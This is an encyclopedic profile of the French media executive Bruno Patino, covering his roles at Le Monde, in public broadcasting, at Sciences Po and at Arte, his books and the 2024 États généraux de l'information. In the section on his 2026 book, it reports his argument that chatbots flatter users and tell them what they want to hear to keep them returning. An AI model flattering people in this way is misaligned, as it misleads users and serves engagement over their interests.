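# Bruno Patino's career: Le Monde, public broadcasting, the Sciences Po journalism school and Arte

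## Education and posts before Arte, to 2015

Bruno Patino (born 1965) is a French journalist and media executive. Since 5 July 2020 he has chaired the management board of Arte France, the public company that supplies and pays for the French half of Arte, the Franco-German cultural channel. He previously worked for a newspaper group, a public radio station and the public television company. In the Ministère de la Culture's *Nomination de Bruno Patino à la présidence du directoire d'ARTE France* (2020), two ministers welcomed his appointment and praised him for an understanding of the digital era that he had sharpened in each of these jobs.

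Good evidence supports the compliment for Patino's work at Le Monde. He took over its loss-making website in 2000 and told parliament in 2006 that it was making money. For his work in radio and television, his published biographies mostly list job titles, with slight differences between them.

### Education, Chile and InfoMatin

Patino graduated in 1990 from ESSEC, a business school outside Paris, according to ESSEC Alumni's *Bruno Patino (E90), President of Arte France* (2025). The Reuters Institute's *Bruno Patino* adds a degree from Sciences Po, the Paris institute of political studies, and a master's in international relations from Johns Hopkins University in the United States. The Official Board's *Bruno Patino*, an entry in a commercial directory of executives, also lists a management programme at INSEAD in 2004, when he was already running Le Monde's website.

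It is less clear where Patino earned his doctorate in political science. The Official Board lists it as a 1998 degree from Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne, but he is missing from the university's own directory of people who earned political science doctorates there between 1990 and 2007. The university asked readers to send in corrections, so the directory may be incomplete, but his absence casts doubt on the listing.

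Patino's doctorate may instead have come from Paris 3. In 2000 that university's Latin American studies institute, the Institut des hautes études de l'Amérique latine, published his *Pinochet s'en va*, a 353-page academic book on Chile's transition to democracy between 1988 and 1994. The book looks like a published thesis, but this is a guess based on its subject and its date, two years after he supposedly received the doctorate. The university that awarded the degree remains unconfirmed.

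Patino started out as a journalist for Le Monde in Chile. By 1995 he was in Paris at InfoMatin, a daily newspaper. When a free newspaper appeared in the Stockholm metro that year, InfoMatin sent a small delegation to Sweden to look at it, as his colleague Didier Pourquery later told deputies at a hearing on the crisis of the daily press (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 34*, 2006). Pourquery thought that, given InfoMatin's distribution costs, giving the paper away might have been logical, but it was out of the question for political reasons. Five years later Patino faced another form of the same problem when he had to consider which news a publisher can charge for and which it has to give away.

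### Le Monde Interactif and lemonde.fr

Patino returned to the Le Monde group in 1999, and in July 2000 he became general director of Le Monde Interactif, the subsidiary that published lemonde.fr.

Le Monde went online in 1995 with little more than a reproduction of its front page. Fearing for its print sales, it then charged visitors to read its content, at a time when paying online was awkward for most people. In 1997 the site of Libération, a rival daily, overtook it. Mesquita (2017) recounts this history in *The transition of a traditional newspaper to the internet age*, drawing on the books of the press historian Patrick Eveno and interviews with two people at Le Monde. After a study trip to the United States, the newspaper's management founded Le Monde Interactif in June 1998 as a separate company. Jean-François Fogel, later Patino's co-author, was among those who argued for it. The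 separation was meant to let the web team develop its own culture, without which it would go on copying the paper. Le Monde could not afford the venture alone, so Grolier Interactive Europe, a branch of the Matra-Hachette group, took 34% of the capital.

In the first year, traffic quadrupled to about two million visitors a month. Advertising earned 4.7 million francs and paid links another million, less than 900,000 euros in total. The company was losing around 10 million francs (1.5 million euros) a year. In May 2000, it turned the site into a general portal with eight themed channels, plus side projects for mobile phones and interactive television. The portal cost 800,000 euros, of which 560,000 went on publicity. Consultants working for Le Monde's management concluded that it was diluting the newspaper's name among many partners and links. Two months after the launch, Jean-Marie Colombani,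 the director of Le Monde, brought in Patino.

According to Mesquita, Patino's remedy was to go back to news. Dolbeau-Bandin, who was doing fieldwork in both the print and web newsrooms at the time, dates the site's restructuring into five themed channels to 22 January 2001 in *« Lecture communicationnelle » des changements identitaires liés à la mise en ligne* (2003). Patino made the larger change in April 2002, when he introduced a mix of free and subscriber-only content.

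In 2004 anyone could read the last six days of newspaper articles on the site for free, with pop-ups and advertisements that played sound. Subscribers paid for the archive back to 1987 (25 articles a month), news-agency dispatches, and a growing share of the web team's own material. A subscription initially cost 5 euros. If that was a monthly charge, the nearly 60,000 subscribers in 2004 brought in about 3.6 million euros a year, four times the site's total revenue in its first year. The site was profitable by 2004.

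| Date | Audience | Finances | Web staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 2 million visitors a month | Loss of about 1.5 million euros a year | 25 | Mesquita |
| 2000 | 40,000 visitors a day | | | Assemblée nationale |
| 2001 | | | 41 | Dolbeau-Bandin |
| 2004 | 15 million visits a month | Profit; nearly 60,000 subscribers | | Mesquita |
| Early 2006 | 800,000 to 900,000 visitors a day | Profit; 9 million euros of revenue before advertising | 44 | Assemblée nationale |

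The figures for 2000 and 2006 come from Patino's own evidence to the deputies, and they imply that the daily audience grew about twentyfold. The 2000 figure looks low, because two million visitors a month cannot be much less than 65,000 a day. Starting from 65,000, the audience still grew about thirteenfold. French households were getting connected to the internet in these years, so any decent news site would have had some of this increase. That less easily explains how the site grew with almost no extra staff. Dolbeau-Bandin counted 30 journalists and 11 others on the web side in 2001, and Patino gave a total of 44 in 2006, a small increase even allowing for different ways of counting.

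Patino acknowledged that nine million euros was still small compared with the turnover of a national daily. He told the deputies that American newspapers were earning 8 to 10% of their revenue online, a much larger share than Le Monde's.

#### Was the site taking readers from the paper?

Patino had several answers to the worry that a free website would take readers from the paper. He said that about 85% of the people who used the site never read the paper, and about 85% of the paper's readers never went to the site. A third group used both, and to his surprise its share was not growing. People spent 33 minutes a day with the paper, mostly at home or on public transport, and nine or ten minutes on the site, mostly at work or university. He argued that if Le Monde closed the site, its users would go to other newspapers' sites, or to Yahoo and Google. He also noted that when the print workers'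 union blocked the presses and the paper did not come out, visits to lemonde.fr rose by less than 1%.

The strike evidence shows that missing an issue does not make people who already buy a newspaper switch to a screen. But the greater danger to a newspaper is that 25-year-olds never start buying one, and a one-day strike provides no evidence about them. Most of the site's visitors were under 35. The 85% figures have the same weakness, since two audiences can be quite separate today because one of them no longer replaces the readers it loses. Patino's argument about rival sites is stronger, because he accepts that print may lose these readers anyway and considers who will gain them.

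Le Monde's management later accepted part of the objection. In March 2010, two years after Patino had left, it decided to withdraw most of the free newspaper articles from the site in stages. According to Mesquita, the problem was that the group was giving away what it sold at the newsstand.

#### Two newsrooms

Staff inside the company had a different complaint. Dolbeau-Bandin observed and interviewed print and web staff between December 2000 and July 2001, and found that about 300 print journalists had no part in making the site and did not want one. They referred to their web colleagues as "eux" (them) or "là-bas" (over there). They felt betrayed because the web staff had not come up through Le Monde, and would have preferred an electronic branch inside their own newsroom. The web journalists complained of working in a separate building, but admitted that they would not exist without Le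 Monde. A liaison unit of three people, under a former editor-in-chief of the newspaper, was meant to bring the two groups closer. It reassured the print journalists, but others saw it as an attempt to seize power for the print newsroom. Dolbeau-Bandin concluded that the print newsroom was strong enough to make a web project it disliked fail, and gave the portal as her example.

Patino said that when France won the handball world championship in Paris one Sunday afternoon, his team put the result online at half past six. At seven, the newspaper's editors berated them, saying that Le Monde's readers should learn the news from the paper at one o'clock the next afternoon.

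Patino thought the separation had been justified. In 2000, 87% of the pages that visitors opened on lemonde.fr reproduced the newspaper; by early 2006, only 20% did. He took this as proof that a new medium had emerged. But a page view can be a forum thread or an archive search as well as a piece of journalism, so the statistic measures what visitors used more than what the web journalists wrote. It does show that by 2006 the site no longer relied mainly on copied articles, which was the goal of founding the subsidiary. The physical separation ended in September 2009, when the web team moved into the newspaper's headquarters because the group could no longer afford two rents.

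At the hearing, Patino also explained what he thought journalists were for. He argued that plain facts, such as a sports result or the list of a new government, had become a commodity that readers expected to get free. A journalist who only passed on facts was competing with the sources themselves, bloggers and search algorithms, and would lose. While Le Monde was planning a new version of the paper, he and his colleagues had taken an issue and marked in yellow everything they already knew before opening it. He thought the paper should sort the news, rank it and put it into perspective, rather than add more of what they had marked. This is an attractive position for a serious newspaper, and a convenient one, since nobody would pay for raw news. The 2002 subscription model does not fit it very well, because it gave away the newspaper's considered articles and charged for news-agency dispatches.

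### Télérama and the Le Monde board crisis

By February 2006 Patino was also running Télérama, the group's weekly on television and the arts, and he was still president of both businesses in the summer of 2007. He was then promoted to the group's top board, just after a fight over who controlled it.

Le Monde had the two-tier structure that French law allows companies to adopt. A management board (*directoire*) runs the business, and a supervisory board (*conseil de surveillance*) appoints and oversees the managers. Arte France has the same structure. At Le Monde, the journalists' own society, the Société des rédacteurs du Monde, also had power. The German weekly Jungle World described it as a mixture of self-management body and staff council.

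In the spring of 2007 the journalists voted on whether Colombani should continue, and he fell well short of a majority. The supervisory board, which had the legal power to appoint, was due to meet on 4 June to confirm him or, if its members could agree on one, choose a successor. One member, Claude Perdriel, who ran the magazine Le Nouvel Observateur, campaigned to keep him. Colombani still had to go, because the board was not going to impose a chief whom the newsroom had rejected.

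Le Monde's new team was photographed on 5 July 2007, with Pierre Jeantet as president, Patino as vice-president and Éric Fottorino as director of the newspaper. Patino, then 42, was to become chief executive after three years, halfway through the six-year term, according to the AFP caption to Laban-Mattei's photograph of the three men, *France-Medias-Le Monde* (2007).

All three resigned on 19 December 2007, after less than six months together, in a dispute with the journalists' society over the group's finances. The encyclopedia article *Éric Fottorino* quotes only the managers' side, with Fottorino telling the radio station France Inter that the society was playing arsonist and firefighter at once. Jeantet and Patino confirmed on 4 January 2008 that they were leaving, but Fottorino changed his mind and stayed. By March he was chairing the management board, and he presented the supervisory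 board with a plan for 2008 to 2010 that involved redundancies, as Jungle World reported.

Patino stood by the collective resignation even though one of the three withdrew from it, and he lost the succession as a result. It is difficult to judge from Fottorino's remark alone whether he was right about the money. The group was in trouble both before and after this team. Its advertising revenue fell by half between 2001 and 2010, and it needed another recovery plan in mid-2010. Lemonde.fr was by then the most visited general news site in France, with about 100,000 paying subscribers, but it could not make up for the lost advertising revenue.

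### France Culture and France Télévisions

Later in 2008 Patino moved into public broadcasting as director of France Culture, the national station for ideas and the arts, and he stayed until 2010. France Culture belongs to the public group Radio France, which answered to parliament for all its stations. In September 2009 deputies questioned the group's head, Jean-Luc Hees, about how it had carried out its 2006–2009 contract with the state, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 08* (2009). The following July a committee of the Sénat (2010) approved the draft of the next contract and attached ten recommendations. The first concerned the costs of France Bleu, the group's network of local stations.

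This makes a station director's own results hard to isolate. In the 2011–12 parliamentary session, after Patino had left, Radio France told deputies that France Culture had twice beaten its record for cumulative audience and had reached 1.8%, according to the minutes of the Assemblée nationale. Cumulative audience is the share of people who tune in at some point in the day. Patino may deserve some of the credit, because a director's changes to a schedule can take a year or two to attract listeners, but his successor has at least as good a claim to it.

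From 2010 to 2015 Patino was a senior executive at France Télévisions, the public television company. Sources describe his responsibilities differently. The ministry called him director general of programmes. The Reuters Institute says he was responsible for commissioning programmes and for digital operations. Series Mania's *Bruno Patino*, a speaker's profile from the television festival, similarly lists programmes and digital development. Oxford Podcasts' *Bruno Patino*, the listing for a talk he gave in November 2015, calls him the former director of "digital, strategy and TV channels".

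These versions are compatible if his responsibilities changed over the five years, which would be normal, and the ministry may have shortened the title. Most of them put Patino in charge of both digital services and either programmes or channels. He therefore had authority over the established business as well as its digital side at France Télévisions, whereas at Le Monde he had run the website from outside the newspaper, with the newsroom against him.

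None of the four profiles mentions a programme he ordered or cancelled, an audience he gained, or a critic he had to answer in this post, and a title is poor evidence of success in a company of that size. Alongside all these jobs, he had headed the Sciences Po School of Journalism since 2007. In 2015 he left France Télévisions to become editorial director of Arte France.

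## Dean, author and chair of a national consultation on news

Patino was dean of a journalism school for thirteen years while he ran media companies. He has also written several books, alone or with a co-author, on how the internet affects the press and its readers. In 2024 he chaired the steering committee of the États généraux de l'information, the French national consultation on the future of news. He at first welcomed the internet as a new medium, but later warned against the companies that profit from it and, more recently, against artificial intelligence.

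### The Sciences Po School of Journalism

Sciences Po opened its graduate school of journalism in 2004. Patino ran it from 2007, when he became vice-president of the Le Monde group, until 2020, when he became head of Arte France. Le Nouvel Esprit Public's *Le métavers, ou l'autre monde* (2022), the record of a discussion with him, gives the same dates. He has remained an associate professor at the school, according to Series Mania.

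Patino always had another job, so he can't have been a full-time dean, and others handled much of the daily running. Agnès Chauveau, a media historian, was executive director in the earlier years. Alice Antheaume, who had been Patino's associate dean, later took over that post. She also kept a blog on Slate.fr about how digital technology was changing journalism, according to Online News Association's *Alice Antheaume*, and published a book on the subject in 2013, *Le journalisme numérique*, listed in European Journalism Observatory's *Alice Antheaume*. The school very likely taught what its deputy head was writing about. It is harder to say how much of the curriculum Patino changed himself.

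The encyclopedia article *Sciences Po Journalism School* lists 165 students and 160 academic staff, most of whom are presumably working journalists who teach a few hours a week. In 2022 Le Figaro ranked the school the best journalism school in France, ahead of its older rivals in Lille and Paris. Patino may deserve some of the credit, but he had left two years earlier, and the Sciences Po name attracts strong applicants whoever is dean.

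The journalist Marie Mawad is now dean. She and Antheaume, who is still executive director, represented the school before the National Assembly's inquiry into public broadcasting on 11 December 2025 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 7*, 2025). The inquiry questioned Patino four months later.

### From a new medium to a market for attention

Patino wrote *Une presse sans Gutenberg* (2005) with Jean-François Fogel, who had argued for founding Le Monde Interactif. They held that the internet was a new medium rather than another way of delivering a newspaper, and that publishers would lose control over what people read and in what order. Patino made much the same case to the deputies in 2006. In *La Condition numérique* (2013), the two described being connected as a permanent condition of people's lives rather than a service they switch on. Patino's *Télévisions* (2016) applied the argument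 to viewers who did not need a channel's schedule.

These dates come from Urteaga (2026), *Le temps de l'obsolescence humaine*, a review of Patino's latest book. Series Mania puts all three a year earlier, but the later dates are the usual ones. Urteaga also writes that Patino's doctorate is from Paris 3, which fits, since that university's institute published his book on Chile.

In *La Civilisation du poisson rouge* ("the goldfish civilisation", 2019), Patino turned from the press to its readers. The book, subtitled "a short treatise on the market for attention", sold very well. In this market, platforms give their service away and sell advertisers the time that people spend on it. More scrolling gives them more time to sell, so they have a reason to design alerts and feeds that bring people back, whether or not those people are later glad they returned.

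The book takes its title from its opening example, a measurement that nobody seems to have made. Patino writes that Google's engineers worked out that a goldfish can pay attention for eight seconds, and then measured the attention span of the generation that grew up with connected screens at nine. In 2017 Simon Maybin of the BBC looked into a nearly identical claim, which had spread from a 2015 Microsoft report that put goldfish at nine seconds and humans at eight, and could find no research behind the numbers. Psychologists told him that an average attention span means little, because how long people concentrate depends on what they are doing.

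Patino's economic argument holds without the goldfish comparison, since companies can compete for people's time without shortening anyone's attention span. He still gives a good account of why platforms want more of our time, but his evidence that they have damaged our ability to concentrate is weaker without the comparison.

Patino knew this market as a seller, because lemonde.fr under him had also given articles away and sold advertising around them. The comparison is limited, since a news site of that period had nothing like the personal data or recommendation systems of a modern platform. But both used free content to attract attention they could sell to advertisers, as newspapers had done for a century before him.

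*Tempête dans le bocal* ("storm in the bowl") followed in January 2022, after two years of the pandemic had moved much of work and social life onto screens. Patino argued that people were now living inside the network more than being distracted by it. In *Submersion* (2023), he argued that there is too much to watch, read and hear, so people let algorithms choose for them. The librarian Syren (2024), in *Petit poisson (rouge) deviendra grand…*, treats *Submersion* as the end of a trilogy on digital addiction.

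### The États généraux de l'information

President Emmanuel Macron launched the consultation in October 2023. Bruno Lasserre chaired its steering committee, and Christophe Deloire, the head of the press-freedom organisation Reporters sans frontières, was its general delegate. CESE, the state's economic, social and environmental council, listed Nathalie Collin, Camille François and Anne Perrot as the other original members. Lasserre's term as chair ended in January 2024, and Patino succeeded him. Deloire died on 8 June, and the committee dedicated its report to him.

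The timing affects how much of the result can be attributed to Patino. He did not choose the five working groups, about fifty people in all, which had started work in October 2023. Antheaume and Mawad each sat on one. The groups submitted their reports on 31 May 2024. Patino led the stage at which the committee decided what to keep. In all, the consultation held 174 hearings and 22 regional meetings and received more than 500 proposals. The final report, *Protéger et développer le droit à l'information* (États généraux de l'information, 2024), came out on 12 September with fifteen proposals, nine for France and six for Europe, and two recommendations to the news industry.

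#### Platforms and AI

The committee wanted platforms to pay a compulsory contribution on digital advertising to help fund news. Until then, the state would use its own budget to fight disinformation and to cut payroll charges on permanent jobs for journalists. The committee also wanted to encourage large advertisers to spend more with news media and to disclose how they split their budgets between news and platforms. Only the state, as an advertiser itself, would have to disclose its split.

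For the contribution, the committee cited a Californian bill inspired by a Canadian law. California had shelved the bill three weeks earlier in return for a funding deal with Google, and Meta had responded to the Canadian law by removing news from Facebook and Instagram. Another of the fifteen proposals would address such removals. It would forbid very large platforms from hiding or delisting news sites and require them to display news on equal terms with other content. The model is the Bichet law of 1947, which guaranteed every newspaper a place at the newsstand.

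The committee's most unusual idea was "pluralism of algorithms". At present, the company that hosts posts also decides which ones each user sees. The committee proposed separating these functions, so that someone could stay on a social network but get recommendations from a different supplier. Its options ranged from more settings within the platform, through plug-ins for browsers and apps, to a layer of independent software between platform and user. The idea addresses Patino's main complaint since 2019, because a supplier that did not sell the advertising would have less reason to keep people scrolling. It is also the hardest to carry out. Most people never touch their settings, and a rival recommender would need access to data that platforms guard closely.

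On AI, the committee recommended that news publishers set up a collective body to manage their rights. The "neighbouring right" lets publishers claim payment when a platform shows extracts of their articles. The committee reasoned that this right belongs to an economy based on links, in which a search engine displays a headline and the reader may click on it. A generative AI system uses the article to produce an answer, and the reader may never see a link. The committee expected publishers to be paid instead for what their content contributes to the answer. It thought this would probably require a collective licence, or even a statutory one, under which the law permits the use in exchange for payment.

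This was a sound assessment of where the business was going, but the committee relied on the industry to act voluntarily. The largest publishers have the least need to negotiate collectively. Le Monde had signed its own deal with OpenAI in March 2024, six months before the report, and each such deal removes a strong publisher from any joint negotiation.

#### Owners and newsrooms

The committee was more cautious about media owners. It proposed that shareholders tell the newsroom in advance, with reasons, when they intend to appoint a new editor, and that an ethics committee be able to give a public opinion. It rejected stronger proposals, saying they would not suit every situation. The Le Monde group has stronger protections. Its newsrooms can veto the appointment of their director and, since 2023, a dismissal in mid-term. Patino knew the power of that group's journalists at first hand, having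 resigned in 2007 after a dispute with their society.

In *Etats généraux de l'information* (2024), the journalists' unions SNJ, SNJ-CGT and CFDT-J welcomed many of the report's recommendations but found others vague or unambitious, which they attributed to a compromise meant to satisfy press owners. They also thought the report covered working conditions very little, although it did at last acknowledge that journalists were getting poorer.

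The investigative news site Mediapart objected to the committee's whole approach, arguing that it treated technology as almost the only threat and overlooked the political and economic actors, some inside the media, who use technology for their own ends.

This is too strong as a description of the report. The committee proposed a new limit on media concentration that would cover all types of media together and be based on how many people a group reaches. It also wanted an independent director on the boards of groups that own several kinds of media, and stronger protection of journalists' sources. The objection works better against the remedies. The committee was ready to impose obligations on Google and Meta, but a French owner who wanted to install a compliant editor would mostly have had to give notice and listen. One can make a similar complaint about Patino's books, which generally blame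 platforms and seldom newspaper owners.

#### From report to law

In December 2023, a deputy asked Lasserre how the consultation would avoid producing a report that nobody put into practice, according to the minutes of the Assemblée nationale. Patino and Perrot appeared before the deputies again on 26 March 2025 to discuss the report (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 37*, 2025).

It is unclear how many of the nine French proposals had become law by late 2026. The European proposals were bound to take longer. Adding a right to reliable information to the EU treaty needs the agreement of every member state, and the plans for algorithms and for a tougher law on platforms depend largely on revising two EU regulations, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. The committee expected work on revising the Digital Services Act to start only in 2027, after a review due that February.

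The consultation has influenced the debate more easily. Fondation de France, a charitable foundation, credits it with drawing attention to concerns about news that are now widely shared.

### Agents and the "economy of the relationship"

In 2025 Patino said that the media were moving from an era of platforms to one of agents, AI systems that search, select and act on a person's behalf. The remark continues the committee's reasoning about links. A platform may rank a publisher's article high or low, but the reader still sees it and can choose it. If an agent reads twenty articles and summarizes them in a paragraph, the publisher loses the reader's visit, and the reader may not know who did the work.

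He developed the idea in *Le temps de l'obsolescence humaine* ("the time of human obsolescence"), a 208-page book that Grasset published in March 2026, according to Atlantico (2026). As Urteaga summarises it, Patino divides the digital revolution into three periods. The first, access, began with the invention of the web in 1989. Anyone could copy and exchange texts, sounds and images, and institutions lost some of their authority over knowledge. The second, propagation, began with the iPhone in 2007 and brought permanent connection, social networks and the attention economy. In the third, which began when ChatGPT appeared in 2022, real and synthetic material have become so mixed that people can no longer tell them apart.

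Patino thinks the business model is also changing, from an economy of attention to an "economy of the relationship". A chatbot's maker wants it to be the first service people turn to for homework, work and private decisions. To achieve this, he argues, the chatbot tells people what they want to hear, and they keep coming back because it seems to care about their happiness. This account of the incentive is plausible, but people who pay for a chatbot to do their work will also leave if its answers are wrong, so flattery can drive customers away in a way it never did on a social network.

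Some of the book's evidence is less careful than its argument. Patino states that more than a quarter of new releases on Spotify are synthetic music. He may have named the wrong company, since Deezer, a French competitor, reported that 28% of the tracks uploaded to its own service in September 2025 were synthetic. Deezer added that these tracks made up only about 0.5% of listening. Uploads that hardly anyone plays are a problem for the service and for musicians' royalties, but they are weak evidence that people are losing touch with what is authentic.

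He also writes that people spend nearly half their waking hours in front of screens, and more than 18 hours a week on social networks. If people are awake sixteen hours a day, they spend nearly 56 hours a week in front of screens, about a third of it on social networks. Much of the rest is probably work, films and television.

The most important part of Patino's case about AI concerns loneliness. He cites a 2024 Harvard study in which 24% of Americans aged 18 to 29 reported serious loneliness, and he sees chatbots as a response to a problem that earlier technology helped to create. In September 2026 he went further, saying in a television interview that AI systems "isolate us by keeping us company all the time", as Nicolle (2026) reported in *Pour Bruno Patino, « les IA nous isolent en nous accompagnant »*.

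The Harvard figure cannot support Patino's claim, because it shows how many young people are lonely but not why. Better evidence comes from Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI, who followed 981 people using ChatGPT over four weeks in 2025. Those who used it most each day ended up lonelier and socialised less. But the participants chose how long to use it, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. Patino could be right about the direction of the effect, but he stated it more confidently than the evidence justified at the time.

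According to Public Sénat's page for the same interview, *Bruno Patino, penser l'Intelligence artificielle* (2026), Patino once thought the digital revolution promised a more equal world with freely shared knowledge, and he regrets that technology giants used it to exploit personal data and attention. He now wants people to think through their relationship with AI and put human beings back at the centre. This aim is hard to disagree with, but it is much less specific than what his committee had proposed two years earlier.

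## Arte: Patino's strategy and its results

Patino has had eleven years at Arte to act on his argument that viewers no longer need a channel's schedule. Arte has grown in that time, most clearly online, though his predecessor and his German partners also deserve credit. Some of the figures he quotes suggest a larger or younger audience than stricter measures do.

### Two countries and three bodies

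A Franco-German treaty created Arte on 2 October 1990, the day before German reunification, to bring the peoples of Europe closer together through culture. Patino told ESSEC Alumni that many people at the time doubted whether a united Germany would stay attached to Europe.

Arte consists of three bodies. Arte France is a public company whose largest shareholder is France Télévisions, with 45%, according to State Media Monitor's *ARTE France*. Arte Deutschland represents the two German public broadcasters, ARD and ZDF. Arte GEIE, in Strasbourg, runs the channel, and its newsroom produces the same news in French and German.

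Patino explained how Arte's French and German sides work together when he testified to the 2026 inquiry on 7 April (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 61*, 2026). Both sides pay the same amount into the GEIE, "to the euro", and supply the same number of minutes of programmes in each genre. They track the minutes in a table that the French also call by its German name, the *Mengengerüst*. A general assembly with six representatives from each side adopts the GEIE's budget and appoints its four-member management committee. Every strategic decision needs the agreement of both countries.

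Every programme needs the agreement of both the French and German sides. A French producer first submits a project to one of Arte France's programme units. If the unit likes it, the project goes to an internal committee led by the editorial director, which keeps written minutes. About a month later, the French and German sides and the GEIE discuss it at a joint programme conference in Strasbourg. Arte France can sign a contract only if they all agree. German projects go through the same process, starting on the German side. Patino said that one side turns down the other's proposals "all the time".

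Patino has less freedom than the head of an ordinary channel. His German partners had to agree to any strategy he set for Arte, which limits how much credit or blame he can take for it.

The two languages also shaped what Arte shows. When the channel started, translating a broadcast live was almost impossible, and studio guests have to speak either French or German. Arte therefore concentrated on programmes that it could dub or subtitle in advance, such as documentaries, fiction and filmed performances. It still makes very few studio programmes, one of which is the daily discussion programme *28 minutes*.

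This restriction became an advantage online, because a good history documentary is still worth watching after three years and a talk show usually isn't. Patino also argues that the restriction pushed Arte into digital technology early. He says that Arte more or less invented catch-up television in France and was making podcasts in 2002. Bilingualism is a good explanation for the documentaries but a weaker one for the technology, since a broadcaster with no live programmes could just as easily have stayed on television.

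### Editorial director, then president

When Patino arrived as editorial director in 2015, Véronique Cayla, the chair of the management board, had just won a second five-year term, according to Méditerranée Audiovisuelle's *FRANCE / Arte*. The supervisory board chose him to succeed her from July 2020. Boris Razon, a former editor-in-chief of lemonde.fr, took over his old job that September.

Patino also became president of Arte GEIE. He told the inquiry that he held the post from 2020 to 2024, but a trade press notice, *Changement à la tête d'ARTE G.E.I.E* (2024), dates his presidency from January 2021. The later date is more likely, because each presidency lasts four years and his ended on 31 December 2024. Heike Hempel of ZDF took over the next day for four years, with Patino as her vice-president.

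While Patino was still president, Arte joined the European Broadcasting Union, the association of Europe's public broadcasters. The trade site IBC reported that the union's general assembly elected Arte at its meeting in Lausanne. In a joint statement, Patino and Hempel said membership suited Arte's European identity and development strategy.

In December 2025 the supervisory board, chaired by Bernard-Henri Lévy, reappointed Patino to head Arte France for another five years. Patino said that he had applied and defended a plan, as he had in 2020, and that the board voted unanimously after hearing from a recruitment committee. He did not say whether anyone else had applied. He was still in office in November 2026, when Satellifacts' *Ecole nationale supérieure de la photographie* (2026) reported that the culture minister had also made him chair of the national photography school's board.

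### "Eclectisation, platformisation and Europeanisation"

Patino sums up his strategy in these three words, which he used in an interview in 2025 and again before the deputies in 2026. In September 2026 he was still telling journalists that Arte France was trying to "hold its course" (Choppin, 2026, *Festival de la fiction / Arte*).

By "eclectisation" he means a wider range of subjects and forms. His example is a documentary on Britney Spears alongside a recording of the composer and conductor Pierre Boulez, a pairing he thinks would have been inconceivable at Arte ten years earlier. He insists that Arte treats the singer with its usual seriousness. The forms now include animation, video games and virtual reality.

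"Platformisation" means treating the website arte.tv as a publisher of its own programmes. Until 2016 Arte ran a catch-up service, Arte+7, for people who had missed a broadcast. Patino closed it a year after he arrived. By 2025, 65% of the programmes on arte.tv had never been on television. Arte also makes programmes for its YouTube, Twitch and Instagram channels. Patino told the deputies that *Le Dessous des cartes*, Arte's geopolitics programme, used to be teachers' favourite and that social media had made it their pupils' favourite too.

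His best examples are Arte's two biggest successes of 2024. *Samuel* is an animated mini-series in the form of a ten-year-old boy's diary, and *DJ Mehdi* is a documentary series about a French producer of hip-hop and electronic music. Arte designed neither for the television schedule. They show that Arte can have a hit without the help of its television channel, but he chose both examples and gave no viewing figures for them. The 65% describes what is in the catalogue, not what people watch, and may include many concert recordings and bought-in films as well as Arte's own online commissions.

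"Europeanisation" means more languages and more partners outside France and Germany. Patino points to series Arte has co-produced in Icelandic, Italian, Spanish, Norwegian and Danish, and to prizes at Venice and Cannes for films it has backed. Arte shares the credit for those prizes with the films' other backers. Arte France put 9.95 million euros into cinema in 2025.

The growth in languages is a weaker argument for Patino's presidency, because Arte already had six when he took over. When the Ministère de la Culture announced his appointment in June 2020, it credited Cayla with adding English, Spanish, Polish and Italian since 2015. The growth from two languages to six that Patino cited in 2025 therefore came before his presidency, although he may have contributed to it as editorial director. By November 2025 there were seven, according to Vial's *Audiovisuel et avances à l'audiovisuel public*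 (2025), a senator's opinion on the next year's budget. The seventh is probably Romanian, which Pressefeuer's *ARTE erlebt Rekordwachstum*, an Austrian site's summary of Arte's annual results, lists among the channel's new languages.

Cayla had also begun the move online, and the ministers credited her with a large rise in the French audience. Patino inherited a strategy that was already working and that he had helped carry out. He took it further, mainly by commissioning programmes for the platform and for social media.

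### How many people watch Arte?

Patino gave the deputies most of the figures below. The audience shares come from the Assemblée nationale's *Avances audiovisuel public*, the state's performance report for 2025.

| Figure | Who measured it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 26.2 million people a week in France | Patino did not say | How long they watched |
| 3.3 billion video views in 2025 | Médiamétrie, the French audience-measurement company, and the platforms themselves | How many people watched, and for how long |
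| 36 million social media subscribers | Probably the platforms | Whether they watch, and how many follow several accounts |
| 3.1% of television viewing in France and 1.4% in Germany, 2025 | Médiamétrie in France, GfK in Germany | The fall in television viewing as a whole |
| Nearly 20% of the French audience by streaming | Médiamétrie, according to Patino | The size of that audience |

There was no audience target to compare these results with. Arte France's contract with the state ran through 2024, and the two were still negotiating one for 2026 to 2028.

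#### Reach and viewing time

Patino used the weekly figure to argue that Arte was no longer a channel for a small elite. He compared it with 51 million for France Télévisions, a much larger company. The performance report gives a lower figure, 22.1 million viewers a week in France and Germany together, for the channel alone. Patino's total for France presumably includes people who watched online. It may come from Watch, a Médiamétrie tool that measures a television brand's audience across different media, as described in Médiamétrie's *The Year TV / Vidéo 2025* (2026).

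Reach is a generous measure of television audiences, because Médiamétrie counts anyone who watches a channel for ten seconds in a row, according to its *Yearly Mediamat* (2025). On that basis, Arte reached 41.6 million people over four weeks in the season from September 2025 to mid-February 2026, about two-thirds of everyone in France aged four or over. But its share of viewing time was 3.0%. TF1, the largest private channel, reached only 1.4 times as many people but had six times the viewing time, by the figures in Médiamétrie's *Médiamat Semestriel* (2026).

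Arte's share rose from 2.9% in 2023 to a record 3.1% in 2025, but its weekly audience in the two countries fell by 1.8% that year. People watched less television overall, and viewing of Arte fell by less than viewing of other channels. That is still an achievement, though the age of Arte's audience may explain part of it, since older people have been slower to give up television.

#### Views, subscribers and streaming

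The total of 3.3 billion views matches the monthly average of 274.3 million in the performance report. About a quarter of these views were of reels, the very short videos people scroll through on their phones. Without reels, the total was about 2.5 billion. Views rose in 2025 by 16% including reels and by 10% excluding them, so reels accounted for about half of the growth.

Viewing time grew more slowly, by 11%, to 182.5 million hours, according to Pressefeuer. If those hours cover all the views, the average view lasted about three and a half minutes, which is long for social media but very short for a documentary. The view count includes both people who watched a whole film and people who watched for only a few seconds, and the second group makes up a growing share.

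The figure of 36 million subscribers has a similar weakness, since someone who follows Arte on both YouTube and Instagram probably counts twice and may not watch it on either. The number still rose by 20% in a year, probably because more people were finding something they liked. Much of this growth was on the kind of platform that Patino criticises in his books. Arte France has also been earning money from its YouTube channels since September 2025, though only 220,000 euros by the end of that year.

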